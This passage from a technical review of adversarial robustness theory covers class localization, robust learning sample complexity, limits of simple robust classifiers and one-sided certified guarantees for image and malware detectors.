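Protection against false alarms also weakens as the attacker's budget grows. Even with a flat boundary, an attacker who can move inputs a latent distance of 3.7 can push about half of them into a set with probability 0.0001, and one who can move them a distance of 5 can push in 90%. For comparison, a typical vector of 100 latent numbers has a length of about 10.

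The theorem concerns the region that the classifier labels positive, and a defender can gain some safety by making that region larger than the target set. If the defender starts with a flat-sided set of probability 0.0001 and moves the detector's boundary outward by one unit, every member is at least one unit inside the boundary, and the detector wrongly flags 0.3% of non-members. With the same margin, it would wrongly flag 8% of non-members for a set with probability 0.01 and 68% for a set that holds half of the inputs. The last column of the table therefore also shows the share of non-members wrongly flagged with this margin, which falls steeply as the target narrows. That share may still be too high, because at 0.0001 the margin produces about 32 false alarms for every true detection. A scattered target set would produce more.

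### What if real data occupy almost no volume?

Shafahi and colleagues tried to do without a generator. They treat a picture with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube, and assume only that no class is too tightly packed. Let $U_c$ be the peak density of class $c$, on a scale where pictures spread evenly over the whole cube have density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to the class, then the probability that a random member is either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of another class is at least

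$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

(The 2018 paper prints a slightly different exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trace this to a typo and give the form above.)

The strength of the guarantee depends on $U_c$. For a class spread evenly over a box inside the cube, $U_c$ is one divided by the box's volume, and in thousands of dimensions, shortening the box's sides slightly makes its volume far smaller. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 pixel values. If a class fills a box whose sides are 10% shorter than the cube's, the formula gives a negative number even for $\varepsilon = 10$, so it guarantees nothing. Most work on CIFAR-10 limits the attacker to a Euclidean distance of 1 or less, and at that distance the guarantee disappears if the sides are just 0.2% shorter.

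Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, built their reply on this weakness. People recognise photographs despite small changes, so at least one robust classifier seems to exist, and the impossibility results must be assuming something untrue of photographs. They propose that real classes occupy tiny volumes. A class is localized, in the term that three later papers use, if a region $S$ contains at least a share $1-\delta$ of its members and has a volume of at most

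$$\mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

Pal and colleagues prove that localization is necessary for a robust classifier to exist. In the region that a classifier labels "dog", dog pictures within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary are vulnerable, because an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can push them out. A robust classifier must therefore have nearly all dog pictures in the core that remains when this outer layer is removed. If the data is scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the core has at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of the region's volume. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, that is about one part in $10^{36}$. As before, nearly all of a high-dimensional region lies in its outer layer, but the conclusion is now that no robust classifier exists unless the class is packed into a minute core.

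The theorem requires at least one class to be localized. If all classes are equally common, it requires every class to be localized, in a weaker form. A detector with an overall error of 1% can miss every member of a rare target set that has probability 0.0001, and the localized class may then be "everything else". The peeling argument applies to the rare set only if the specification separately limits how often the detector misses members of that set.

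To show that localization can make the earlier bounds uninformative, Pal and colleagues constructed an example on a high-dimensional sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a chosen pole, with its distances from the pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The polar class has infinite peak density, which makes the bound from Shafahi and colleagues uninformative. Even so, a flat cut through the sphere is a robust classifier. An attacker who can move points by at most 0.01 can push out of the cap only those more than 0.09 from the pole, which are a tenth of the polar class.

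That polar class holds half of all the data, so it is small in volume without being rare. In the rare-set calculation, a set's size was its share of the pictures, not its volume. A tiny volume alone does not invalidate that calculation. A latent distance of 1 still reaches the same share of members, but it may not translate into a small change to the picture. If no realistic picture lies between a dog and a boat, the generator has to jump from one to the other, and a short latent step can cause a huge visible change. Fawzi and colleagues allow for such jumps in their definition of $\omega$. They also argue in the opposite direction that if people really do resist small changes, then a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space cannot accurately describe natural images.

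### Rarity, volume and separation

Localization alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that it is sufficient if the classes are also separated. Their condition is that each class has its own small region and at most a share $\gamma$ of its members lie within $2\varepsilon$ of any other class's region. The distance is $2\varepsilon$ because the classifier needs a margin of $\varepsilon$ around each region, and the margins should not overlap. A classifier then exists whose error under attack is at most $\delta + \gamma$, but the proof does not show how to learn one from examples.

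Narrowing a specification can change a target set's rarity, volume and distance from everything else by different amounts, and only some of these changes make a system easier to defend.

A set's rarity describes how often its members appear and has no bearing on where they are. Pal and colleagues mention a dataset that is 95% dogs and 5% cats. A classifier that always answers "dog" has 95% robust accuracy on that dataset, however widely the pictures vary. Similarly, a classifier that always answers "not a dog" has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

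If a set of images has a small volume, its members resemble each other closely compared with all possible arrangements of pixels. Photographs of two identical twins would occupy a tiny part of the space of all images, but the regions for each twin would largely overlap, so no classifier could reliably tell the twins apart, even without an attacker.

A set is well separated when few of its members lie near anything outside it. In another example from Pal and colleagues, every coordinate runs from −1 to 1. One class consists of points whose first coordinate is almost 0, the other of points whose second coordinate is almost 0. The two classes form thin slabs that cross, so there is no gap between them. But few points are near the crossing, so an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can cause errors on only about 10% of points.

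Narrowing the target from dogs to dalmatians makes it rarer and smaller in volume, but probably less well separated from everything else. Merging the other nine CIFAR-10 labels doesn't change the rarity, volume or nearest neighbors of dogs. Neither change provides what the sufficient condition requires. A defender would do better to choose a target with few near neighbors, whether or not it is narrow.

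The idea that a task's difficulty limits robustness goes back to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). The paper proves upper limits on the robustness of two-class classifiers. These limits depend on distinguishability, which measures how far apart the two classes are for a given type of classifier. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixel values, distinguishability is the distance between the average images of the two classes. If that distance is small, no accurate linear classifier can be robust.

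Their example uses images of a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount $a$ in the vertical images and darker by $a$ in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness, but an attacker can reverse its answer by moving an image of $d$ pixels a distance of only $\sqrt{d}\,a$, which can be made arbitrarily small by reducing $a$. In an image of four pixels, a quadratic classifier, which can also use products of pixel values, detects the direction of the line instead, so an attacker has to change the image visibly. Both classifiers have the same two classes and perfect accuracy, so the number of classes cannot explain the difference in robustness. The two types of classifier differ in how well they can tell the classes apart.

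Separation is hard to measure in real photographs. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, object that the conditions from Pal and colleagues give no way to find the regions where real classes localize. They use a pretrained network to turn each picture into a list of features, so that each class forms roughly one bell-shaped cloud. The centers and widths of the clouds then give explicit tests for localization and separation, and a formula for how far an input can move before the answer changes. If the clouds only approximate the real data, the certified accuracy falls by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$, where $\kappa$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch. A divergence of 0.02 therefore lowers certified accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

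On CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 78.2% certified accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier method in their comparison. At a distance of 1.0, the figures are 40.5% and 39.5%. Their method keeps all ten classes. However, the formula depends on how strongly the pretrained network can amplify a small change to a picture, which they estimate by sampling. An underestimate would make the certified radius too large, so these results are not fully proven, as certified results should be.

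The amount of localization that robustness requires also depends on the threat model. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) considers an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount. The necessary volume limit is then proportional to $e^{-k^2/n}$, where $k$ is the number of changed pixels and $n$ is the number of pixels in the image. For an MNIST digit, this factor is 0.92 when $k$ is 8, which requires almost no localization, and about three in a million when $k$ is 100.

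### Localized classes and easier attacks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested these ideas on images at several resolutions. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and synthetic images that a classifier had to attribute to one of ten image generators. Shrinking the same pictures changed the number of pixels but kept the content nearly the same.

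Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues first estimated the volume each class occupies by fitting a box around its pictures, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary most. They express this volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. For the seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the geometric mean of the box's sides shrank from about 0.45 to 0.05. The other two collections showed the same trend. These volumes are rough, because the calculation needs more pictures than dimensions and the researchers got them by making 36 to 100 altered copies of each original. A box around copies of 300 seed photographs could easily be smaller than one around all possible photographs of that seed.

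Still, typical successful attacks change these pictures far too little for the impossibility theorem from Shafahi and colleagues to apply. Its bound can guarantee adversarial examples in high dimensions only if $\pi$ times the attacker's mean squared change per pixel value exceeds $\lambda$. For those attacks, that product was about 0.0003 or less, while even the least localized class had a $\lambda$ of 0.66.

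Models were easier to attack at higher resolutions, even though the classes become more localized, which might be expected to make them safer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 models, covering four network designs, each undefended and with each of three defenses, at four resolutions on the three collections. They then measured the mean squared change an attacker needed to succeed 90% of the time. As the resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, the change needed for the most robust model at each resolution fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for the synthetic images. For food, the typical change per pixel value fell from about 4.5 steps on the 255-step brightness scale to about 1.9.

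Localization is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, so the result contradicts no theorem. The classes may be poorly separated, or the networks may fail to use the separation that exists. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks. An earlier thought experiment by Shafahi and colleagues makes training a plausible cause. If every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a block of identical pixels, the best possible classifier is as robust as before when the attacker's budget grows in proportion to the image. Yet ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, and adversarial training removed most of that effect. Even after adversarial training, however, networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10 than on enlarged digits with the same number of classes and nearly the same number of pixel values, which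 suggests that the variety of the pictures matters too. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* treats concentration as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

The 2026 experiments also partly test the asymmetry in the rare-set calculation, because they compare pushing a picture out of its class with pushing it into one particular class. In theory, the extra distance needed to hit a chosen region of volume $V$ in the cube is only about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V)/\pi}$, which is 1.2 for a hundredth of the cube and 2.1 for a millionth. That proof assumes bounded class densities, an assumption that the localized classes fit poorly. At 400 × 400 pixels, reaching a chosen class took on average 2.3 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an attack that accepted any wrong class, or 1.5 to 2 times the distance. Entering a specific class was harder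 than leaving one, as the calculation predicts, but no pairing of classes made the attack impractical. None of these classes was rarer than about one picture in thirty, so the experiments did not test a target with probability 0.0001.

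## Why a simple concept can still be hard to learn robustly

Even where the geometry allows a robust classifier, a defender has to find it, usually from a limited set of labeled examples. In learning theory, a concept is a rule that gives every input a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a picture shows a dog, and a concept class is the set of rules that might be the true one. The sample complexity of a class is the number of random examples a learner needs to bring its error below a chosen level, with high probability, whichever rule in the class is true. In robust learning, "error" means error under attack.

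A concept can be simple because it has a short description, because a small program can apply it, or because a learner can find it from few examples. These properties often go together in ordinary learning, but under attack a concept can have some of them without the others. A defender who expects a narrow target to have all three may therefore be wrong.

### Two rules that random examples cannot tell apart

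Monotone conjunctions are one of the simplest concept classes. Each is a rule that labels an input of $n$ bits positive only when certain bits are all 1. Without an attacker, the number of examples needed to learn such a rule grows only in proportion to $n$. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) proves that when an attacker can flip $r$ bits, the number grows exponentially in $r$.

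Their proof uses two rules, here called A and B, each with a list of $2r$ bits and no bit in common. If all bit strings are equally likely, a random input satisfies a given rule with probability $2^{-2r}$. The probability that none of $m$ random examples satisfies either rule is

$$\left(1 - 2^{-2r}\right)^{2m}.$$

When that happens, every example has the label "no" whichever rule is true, and the learner has no way to tell A from B. The probability stays above one half as long as

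$$m \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2 \ln\!\big(2^{2r}/(2^{2r}-1)\big)} \;\approx\; 0.35 \times 2^{2r},$$

which is about 355 examples for $r = 5$ and about 363,000 for $r = 10$.

Without an attacker, this ignorance would hardly matter. For $r = 5$, a program that always answers no is wrong on only one input in 1,024. But 62% of random inputs already have at least five of A's ten bits set to 1, and the attacker can flip the rest. From 86% of inputs, the attacker can reach a point that satisfies one rule and not the other, where any answer is wrong under one of the two rules. After an uninformative sample, the classifier's error under attack therefore averages at least 43% over the two rules. Uninformative samples come up at least half the time, so the overall average is at least 21% for any learning method with so few random examples. Gourdeau and colleagues use a simpler and more cautious bound, which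 gives about 10%.

In this example, the rarer concept is harder to learn. The 20-bit rule for $r = 10$ matches about one input in a million and takes about a thousand times as many examples to learn as the 10-bit rule for $r = 5$. However, the attacker is also stronger in the 20-bit case. To show the effect of narrowing alone, the table below keeps the attacker's budget at five flips and lengthens the rule. Its figures come from counting bit strings in the same set-up.

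| Bits in the rule | Inputs that satisfy it | Inputs that five flips can make satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 15% |
| 20 | 1 in about a million | 2% |
| 30 | 1 in about a billion | 0.02% |

The last column also gives the error under attack for a program that always answers no. With a 30-bit rule, a learner will probably never see an input that satisfies the rule, but the program that always answers no is almost always right, because the attacker can rarely change an input enough to satisfy the rule.

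With a 5-bit rule, matching examples are common, and the standard method soon finds the rule. It starts with a list of all $n$ bits and removes any bit that is 0 in a matching example. Each matching example has an even chance of removing a given irrelevant bit, so about 11 are enough for 100-bit inputs. Collecting 11 takes about 350 random examples for a 5-bit rule, 11,000 for a 10-bit rule and 360,000 for a 15-bit rule. Narrowing the target therefore makes the problem harder at first, then easy again once the attacker can't reach the target.

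The easy cases in the table are easy only if the attacker must start from a random input. A malware author can start from a program that is already malicious, or nearly so, so the average over random inputs gives no protection against them.

The result also depends on defining adversarial error in the truth sense, which compares the program's answer with the correct label for the altered input. If the answer only has to match the original input's label, a program that always answers "no" does as well under attack as without one.

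### When a conjunction is learnable

In the truth sense, a learner needs some assumption about the data. Gourdeau shows this with two rules even simpler than A and B, "the first bit is 1" and "the second bit is 1". If these two bits always agree in the data, the learner can't tell the rules apart from a sample of any size, but an attacker can make the rules disagree by flipping either bit. Gourdeau extends the argument to every concept class except trivial ones, which contain either a single rule or two rules that disagree on every input.

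Learning becomes possible again if we assume that flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor $\alpha$. (For equally likely bit strings, $\alpha = 1$.) Conjunctions can then be learned from a number of examples polynomial in $n$, provided the attacker's budget is at most proportional to $\log n$. In the proof, as in the table, the learner finds short rules exactly, and the attacker can rarely flip enough bits to satisfy long ones. If the budget grows faster than $\log n$, the number of examples needed grows faster than any polynomial in $n$.

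For 1,000-bit inputs, a budget of $\log_2 n$ is about ten flips, and the lower bound for that budget is around 350,000 examples. Gourdeau and colleagues also prove that decision lists, which are chains of if-then tests on at most $k$ bits each, are learnable at a logarithmic budget. The number of examples is a polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, and its degree is of order $8^k(1+\alpha)^{2k^2}$. With two bits per test and equally likely inputs, the degree is about 16,000. The proof shows that learning is possible in principle, and Gourdeau and colleagues leave open whether a better method would lower the degree.

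Deployed systems rarely meet either condition. On a CIFAR-10 image, a logarithmic budget would let the attacker change about a dozen of the 3,072 pixel values, while the usual threat model allows changes to all of them. Real features also tend to be correlated. If one feature is an exact copy of another, flipping only one of them produces an input with probability zero, which violates the assumption about $\alpha$.

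A defender may have more than random examples, though. If someone can label any input the learner chooses, $n$ questions are enough to find a conjunction. The learner starts with all bits at 1, sets each bit to 0 in turn, and asks whether the answer changes. Gourdeau proves that questions about inputs close to the training examples don't remove the exponential complexity. A checker does help if it searches around each training example as far as the attacker could go and returns any mistake it finds, much as a red team would. It makes conjunctions learnable without any assumption about the distribution of the data. If the checker searches less far than the attacker can go, learning without such an assumption is impossible for many classes.

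A defender who can write the rule down doesn't need to learn it, so these results matter most for targets such as "dog", which people recognise easily but can specify only by giving examples.

### What a finite VC dimension guarantees

Results are much more favorable when the answer only has to match the original input's label, as in most image experiments. These results rely on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which measures how flexible a concept class is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class's rules can label in every possible combination. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, it is 3, because lines can split three well-placed points in every way but cannot do this for any set of four.

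In ordinary learning, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the learner can pick any rule in the class that fits enough examples. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that this method can fail under attack even when the VC dimension is 1.

A version of their construction with round numbers has 300 inputs, spaced far apart, and the correct answer for each is yes. Each rule in the class answers yes everywhere except at 100 weak spots, which are altered versions of 100 different inputs. No two rules share a weak spot, so no pair of inputs can receive all four combinations of answers, and the VC dimension is at most 1.

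Suppose the data come from only 200 of the inputs, and one of the rules has no weak spots around them. A learner that has seen 100 examples can choose a rule that is robust around all of them. But that rule's 100 weak spots must then lie near the other 200 inputs, half of which belong to the data. On average, at least 50 of the 200 inputs in the data are vulnerable, which is an error under attack of at least 25%. More examples would solve this case, but Montasser and colleagues combine such cases of every size into a single class of VC dimension 1. No method that must choose a rule from this class can learn it robustly, however many examples it has. Idealized adversarial training is such a method, since it picks the rule in the class with the lowest error under attack on the training set.

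The remedy is to let the learner return a predictor outside the class. Learning theorists call such a learner improper. In the example, a majority vote of any three rules has no weak spots, because at most one of the three is wrong at any input. Montasser and colleagues prove that an improper learner can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension, whatever changes the attacker is permitted to make, provided the learner knows which changes are permitted.

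Their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in the VC dimension, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds that way. In August 2026, Montasser, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced the dependence to linear for problems where some rule in the class is perfectly robust. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, published a different proof and also covered problems where no rule is perfect. For a class of VC dimension $d$ that contains a perfectly robust rule, the number of examples needed to get an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$ is

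$$m = O\!\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}\right).$$

Apart from constant factors, this is the same as without an attacker.

Both proofs use bagging, which trains many models on random parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each training run keeps each example with probability one half and finds a rule that is robust on the examples kept. That rule is correct on every permitted alteration of those examples, so a rule that fails near many examples must come from a run that left all of them out. Few runs leave out the same large group, and a class of low VC dimension allows only a limited number of error patterns. Hanneke and Shaeiri deduce that when the procedure is repeated with each example left out in turn, the vote fails on at most $60d$ of the left-out examples, however many there are. With $d = 10$ and 60,000 examples, the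 bound is 600 failures, or 1%.

Robust learning can take a lot of computation even when it needs relatively little data. The procedure, as Hanneke and Shaeiri define it, averages over every subset of the training set. Montasser's method needs a number of training runs proportional to the dual VC dimension, a measure related to the VC dimension $d$ that can be as large as $2^{d+1} - 1$, or 2,047 for $d = 10$. Montasser also proves that for some classes, any learner built on such runs needs at least as many as the dual VC dimension, even with unlimited examples. But for many natural classes, the dual VC dimension is not much larger than $d$.

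Deployed systems don't meet the assumptions here either. The guarantee requires each training run to find the most robust rule on its data, but adversarial training only approximates one. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so for a network with millions of weights the guarantee would require far more images than CIFAR-10 has. Nobody has listed in advance all the changes an attacker can make when rewriting a program or rephrasing a request.

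The guarantee also compares the learner only with the best rule in its class, so if no rule in the class is robust, a learner can meet the guarantee without being robust. Narrowing a specification can reduce the number of examples needed if it lets the defender use a smaller class, but the smaller class must still contain a robust rule.

### When no small classifier is robust

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructs two-class tasks for which small classifiers are accurate but never robust. In one task, every entry in a long list of numbers is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label with 51% probability. With 40,000 entries, those that match the label outnumber those that don't by 800 on average, with a standard deviation of about 200. The sign of the sum of the entries therefore gives the wrong label only about three times in 100,000.

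An attacker who can shift every entry by 0.5 can move the total by 20,000, which easily reverses the answer. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and leaves the error below one in 10,000, so a test with random noise would make this classifier look safe. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier is wrong under attack on at least a fixed share of inputs, no matter how long the list is. A slightly more complex classifier is robust here because it rounds each entry to $+1$ or $-1$ before adding, which undoes the attack completely.

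In Nakkiran's other construction, a robust classifier has to do far more than round. The label is a function of $n$ random bits in the input, and no program can guess it from those bits noticeably better than chance unless it runs for time exponential in $n$. The input also includes a faint hint that gives the label away. A classifier that reads the hint is perfectly accurate, and if the hint is spread over many entries, the classifier also withstands random noise. But an attacker can erase the hint with small changes, and then the only way to get the label is to compute the function. A perfectly robust classifier therefore exists, but it is exponentially slower than the one that reads the hint.

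Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests that a function too hard for networks of a given size would be more realistic. Prach and Lampert cite Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, among works arguing that robust classification may require much larger models.

The tasks in both constructions already have only two classes, so merging labels can't make them easier. A narrow target could even make a system less robust if there is an easy cue for predicting it, because ordinary training will produce a model that relies on the cue and has high accuracy.

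Nakkiran's 40,000-entry example also shows the limits of guarantees based on safety margins. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, prove that classifiers whose scores change gradually need about as many training examples under attack as without one. But their bound on the error includes a penalty for every training example whose score doesn't clear the boundary by twice the amount the attacker can shift it. In Nakkiran's example, the typical margin is 800 and the attacker can shift the total by 20,000, so the bound holds but is too weak to be useful.

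### When the robust rule needs too many examples

Prach and Lampert used a similar hint in a setting where they found that robust learning takes an exponential amount of data, even with unlimited computing time. If a defender has 50,000 training examples, as many as CIFAR-10 has, each input in this setting consists of 23 numbers. The first 22 are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and a fixed table assigns a label to each of the roughly 4.2 million possible patterns. The last number is tiny, and its sign reveals the label.

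A linear classifier that reads this sign is 100% accurate. An attacker can erase the sign, so a robust classifier has to look the pattern up in the table. The learner has seen at most 1.2% of the patterns, and because the labels in the table are random, it can't use those to predict the rest. Its robust accuracy is therefore below 51% on average, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. Each additional entry in the pattern doubles the number of examples needed.

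This is consistent with the finding by Hanneke and Shaeiri that robustness requires no extra data, because their theorem compares ordinary and robust learning within the same class. In the construction by Prach and Lampert, the ordinary learner needs only a single rule that reads the sign. The robust learner needs more data because it has to search the larger class of all possible tables, which has a VC dimension of about 4.2 million. Particular distributions can also reduce the data needed for ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite an example by Schmidt and colleagues (2018), where the data form two bell-shaped clouds. Ordinary learning there needs only a constant number of examples, while robust learning needs a number that grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

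Prach and Lampert also looked for signs of this problem in CIFAR-10. They used networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, which makes a certified radius easy to calculate for each picture. They measured the share of test pictures that a network classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.14 (Euclidean distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1). Each doubling of the training set raised this share by about five percentage points, with total training computation held constant. More computation without more data helped much less, and its benefit leveled off.

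To test whether CIFAR-10 contains hints like the one in their construction, they sorted the 3,072 directions in which pictures can vary, from most variation to least. They then trained networks on pictures that kept only some of these directions.

| Directions kept | Share of variation | Accuracy of ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy of robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
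| First 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| All except the first 512 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| First 16 and all after 512 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The directions after the first 512 contain only 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy using them alone. A robust network can hardly use them, because an attacker can overwrite signals this weak. The first 16 directions are strong enough to survive an attack but contain too little information about the label. CIFAR-10 therefore shares the basic pattern of the theoretical construction, though in a milder form, because the directions in between are both strong and informative.

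Network size doesn't seem to be the obstacle at these budgets. After 3,000 passes over the training pictures, a robust network of eight fully connected layers had nearly perfect certified accuracy on them even at a distance of 1.0, but it did much worse on new pictures. Dai and colleagues found that a network could not fit its training pictures at a large budget, but a different network and much longer training can apparently overcome that problem at a distance of 1.0. Prach and Lampert estimate that it would take at least $10^{31}$ images for each new CIFAR-10 picture to have a neighbor at a distance of about 1. A good learner doesn't need such dense coverage, but with numbers that large, simply collecting examples is not a solution.

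All of these measurements kept the ten classes, so they don't directly show how much data a narrower target would need. But if the amount of data matters this much, then how a defender narrows the target matters too. Merging nine labels into "not dog" keeps all 50,000 training photographs, including 5,000 of dogs. Narrowing the target to dalmatians leaves only the few dog photographs that show a dalmatian.

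## Guaranteeing only one kind of error

A defender can also keep the same target set and training data but guarantee against only one kind of error. A spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and gains nothing if the filter blocks legitimate mail, and a malware author wants a malicious file to pass as safe. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) also lists network traffic filtering, hate speech removal, insurance claims and financial fraud as tasks where attackers want only one kind of error. A one-sided guarantee does nothing against exceptions, such as someone who wants a rival's messages blocked.

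Suppose the closest malicious and harmless files are a distance $D$ apart. If no change of size $\varepsilon$ may alter either answer, $D$ has to be at least $2\varepsilon$, as in the separation condition from Pal and colleagues. If only misses count, the defender can move the boundary right up to the harmless files, so $D$ only has to exceed $\varepsilon$. A one-sided requirement can therefore at most double the guaranteed distance for the hardest files. To guarantee a larger distance, the defender has to flag some unmodified harmless files.

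The proof also gets easier because, to show that a malicious file stays flagged, a defender only needs to know how low its score can go.

### A lower bound from a tangent plane

Pfrommer and colleagues use a detector that flags an input when its score $g$ is positive. They require $g$ to be convex, meaning that its graph curves upward like a bowl. A plane tangent to such a graph lies on or below it everywhere, so the score and its slope at a single input give a lower bound on the score of every other input.

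The detector first turns the input $x$ into a list of features $\varphi(x)$, which may simply be a copy of $x$. The Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)$ is the most by which this step can magnify a change. If the attacker adds a change $\delta$, then

$$g(\varphi(x+\delta)) \;\ge\; g(\varphi(x)) + \nabla g \cdot \big(\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x)\big) \;\ge\; g(\varphi(x)) - \lVert \nabla g \rVert_* \, \mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\, \lVert \delta \rVert .$$

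The first step is the tangent plane, with the gradient $\nabla g$ taken at $\varphi(x)$. The second assumes that the attacker moves in the worst direction. The score stays positive, and the input stays flagged, as long as $\lVert \delta \rVert$ is smaller than the certified radius

$$r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\, \lVert \nabla g(\varphi(x)) \rVert_*}.$$

The dual norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ measures how fast the plane can fall per unit of the attacker's budget, so it depends on how the threat model measures distance. For Euclidean distance, it is the ordinary length of the gradient. If the budget limits the total change summed over all features, the attacker does best by changing only the most sensitive feature, and the dual norm is the largest absolute value among the gradient's entries. If the budget limits each feature separately, the attacker can change them all,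 and the dual norm is the sum of those absolute values.

Suppose a detector has two features, harmless files lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and the score is $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$. A malicious file at $(2, 1)$ has a score of 4 and a gradient of $(4, 2)$.

| Attacker's budget limits | Dual norm of the gradient | Certified radius | Change actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total change | 4 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
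| The Euclidean distance | 4.47 | 0.89 | 1.24 |
| The change to each feature | 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The certified radius is smaller than it needs to be because the bowl flattens as the attacker moves inward, while the plane keeps falling at the same rate.

The method can certify malicious files but not harmless ones, because the tangent plane gives a lower bound on the score and certifying a harmless file takes an upper bound. For example, a harmless file at the origin has a score of −1 and a gradient of zero, so its tangent plane is flat at −1. The file is safe from any Euclidean change smaller than 1, but the plane can't be used to prove this.

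A neural network is convex if all its weights after the first layer are non-negative and it uses a suitable activation function. This restricts what a detector can learn because, without a separate feature step, the inputs it passes must form a convex region, so any blend of two passed inputs also passes. Such a detector could not separate malicious files from harmless ones that form a ring around them. Pfrommer and colleagues avoid this limit by adding the absolute value of each feature as an extra feature. This raises the Lipschitz constant to as much as 2 when the budget limits the total change, and can therefore halve the radius.

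The restriction is less limiting in high dimensions, at least in theory. They tried to rebuild each CIFAR-10 cat in the training set as a blend of all 5,000 training dogs, and each dog as a blend of cats, and never succeeded, so some convex network must label all of those pictures correctly. Such a network is hard to find in practice. Without the extra features, and with no random crops or flips in training, their cat detector reached 73.4% accuracy on the training pictures and 57.3% on new ones, where guessing gets 50%.

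### Digits, cats and malware

Their main experiments protect 3s from being labeled 8s on MNIST, cats from being labeled dogs on CIFAR-10, and malware in a collection called Malimg. For each method, they set the detection threshold so that both classes have the same accuracy on untouched inputs.

Every method had high accuracy on the digits and the malware. Against attacks limited in total change, the convex detector's certified radii matched or exceeded those of every other method on all the datasets, and on Malimg they were about a hundred times larger than those from randomized smoothing. Against attacks limited in Euclidean distance, they were generally slightly smaller than smoothing's. Against attacks limited in how much they change each pixel, a network designed for that limit did far better than the convex detector on the digits, but no better than guessing on cats and dogs.

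The clearest advantage is speed. The table gives the average number of seconds per input to compute a certificate for the total change.

| Method | MNIST 3 against 8 | CIFAR-10 cats against dogs | Malimg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex detector | 0.0016 | 0.0018 | 0.0030 |
| Smoothing with Gaussian noise | 2.2 | 5.8 | 112 |
| Deterministic smoothing | 0.60 | 0.77 | 995 |
| α,β-CROWN, a general verifier | 6.1 | 9.1 | 6.1 |

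The verifier's times are for checking a single radius, on a network that Pfrommer and colleagues kept small so that it would finish.

In the Malimg experiment, 2,949 files from a malware family called Allaple.A stood in for clean files because, according to the appendix, licences generally prevent researchers from sharing clean programs. The protected class was an equally large random sample from the other 24 families. The guarantee therefore covers the broad, mixed side of the task, although the experiment's main description, which refers to identifying Allaple.A, makes it easy to mistake for a result about detecting one family. The experiment also can't show how often the detector would flag real clean software. In a follow-up, the radii varied between families, which Pfrommer and colleagues read as a difference in how far each family lies from the mock clean files. That reading fits the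 geometric argument that separation matters more than narrowness.

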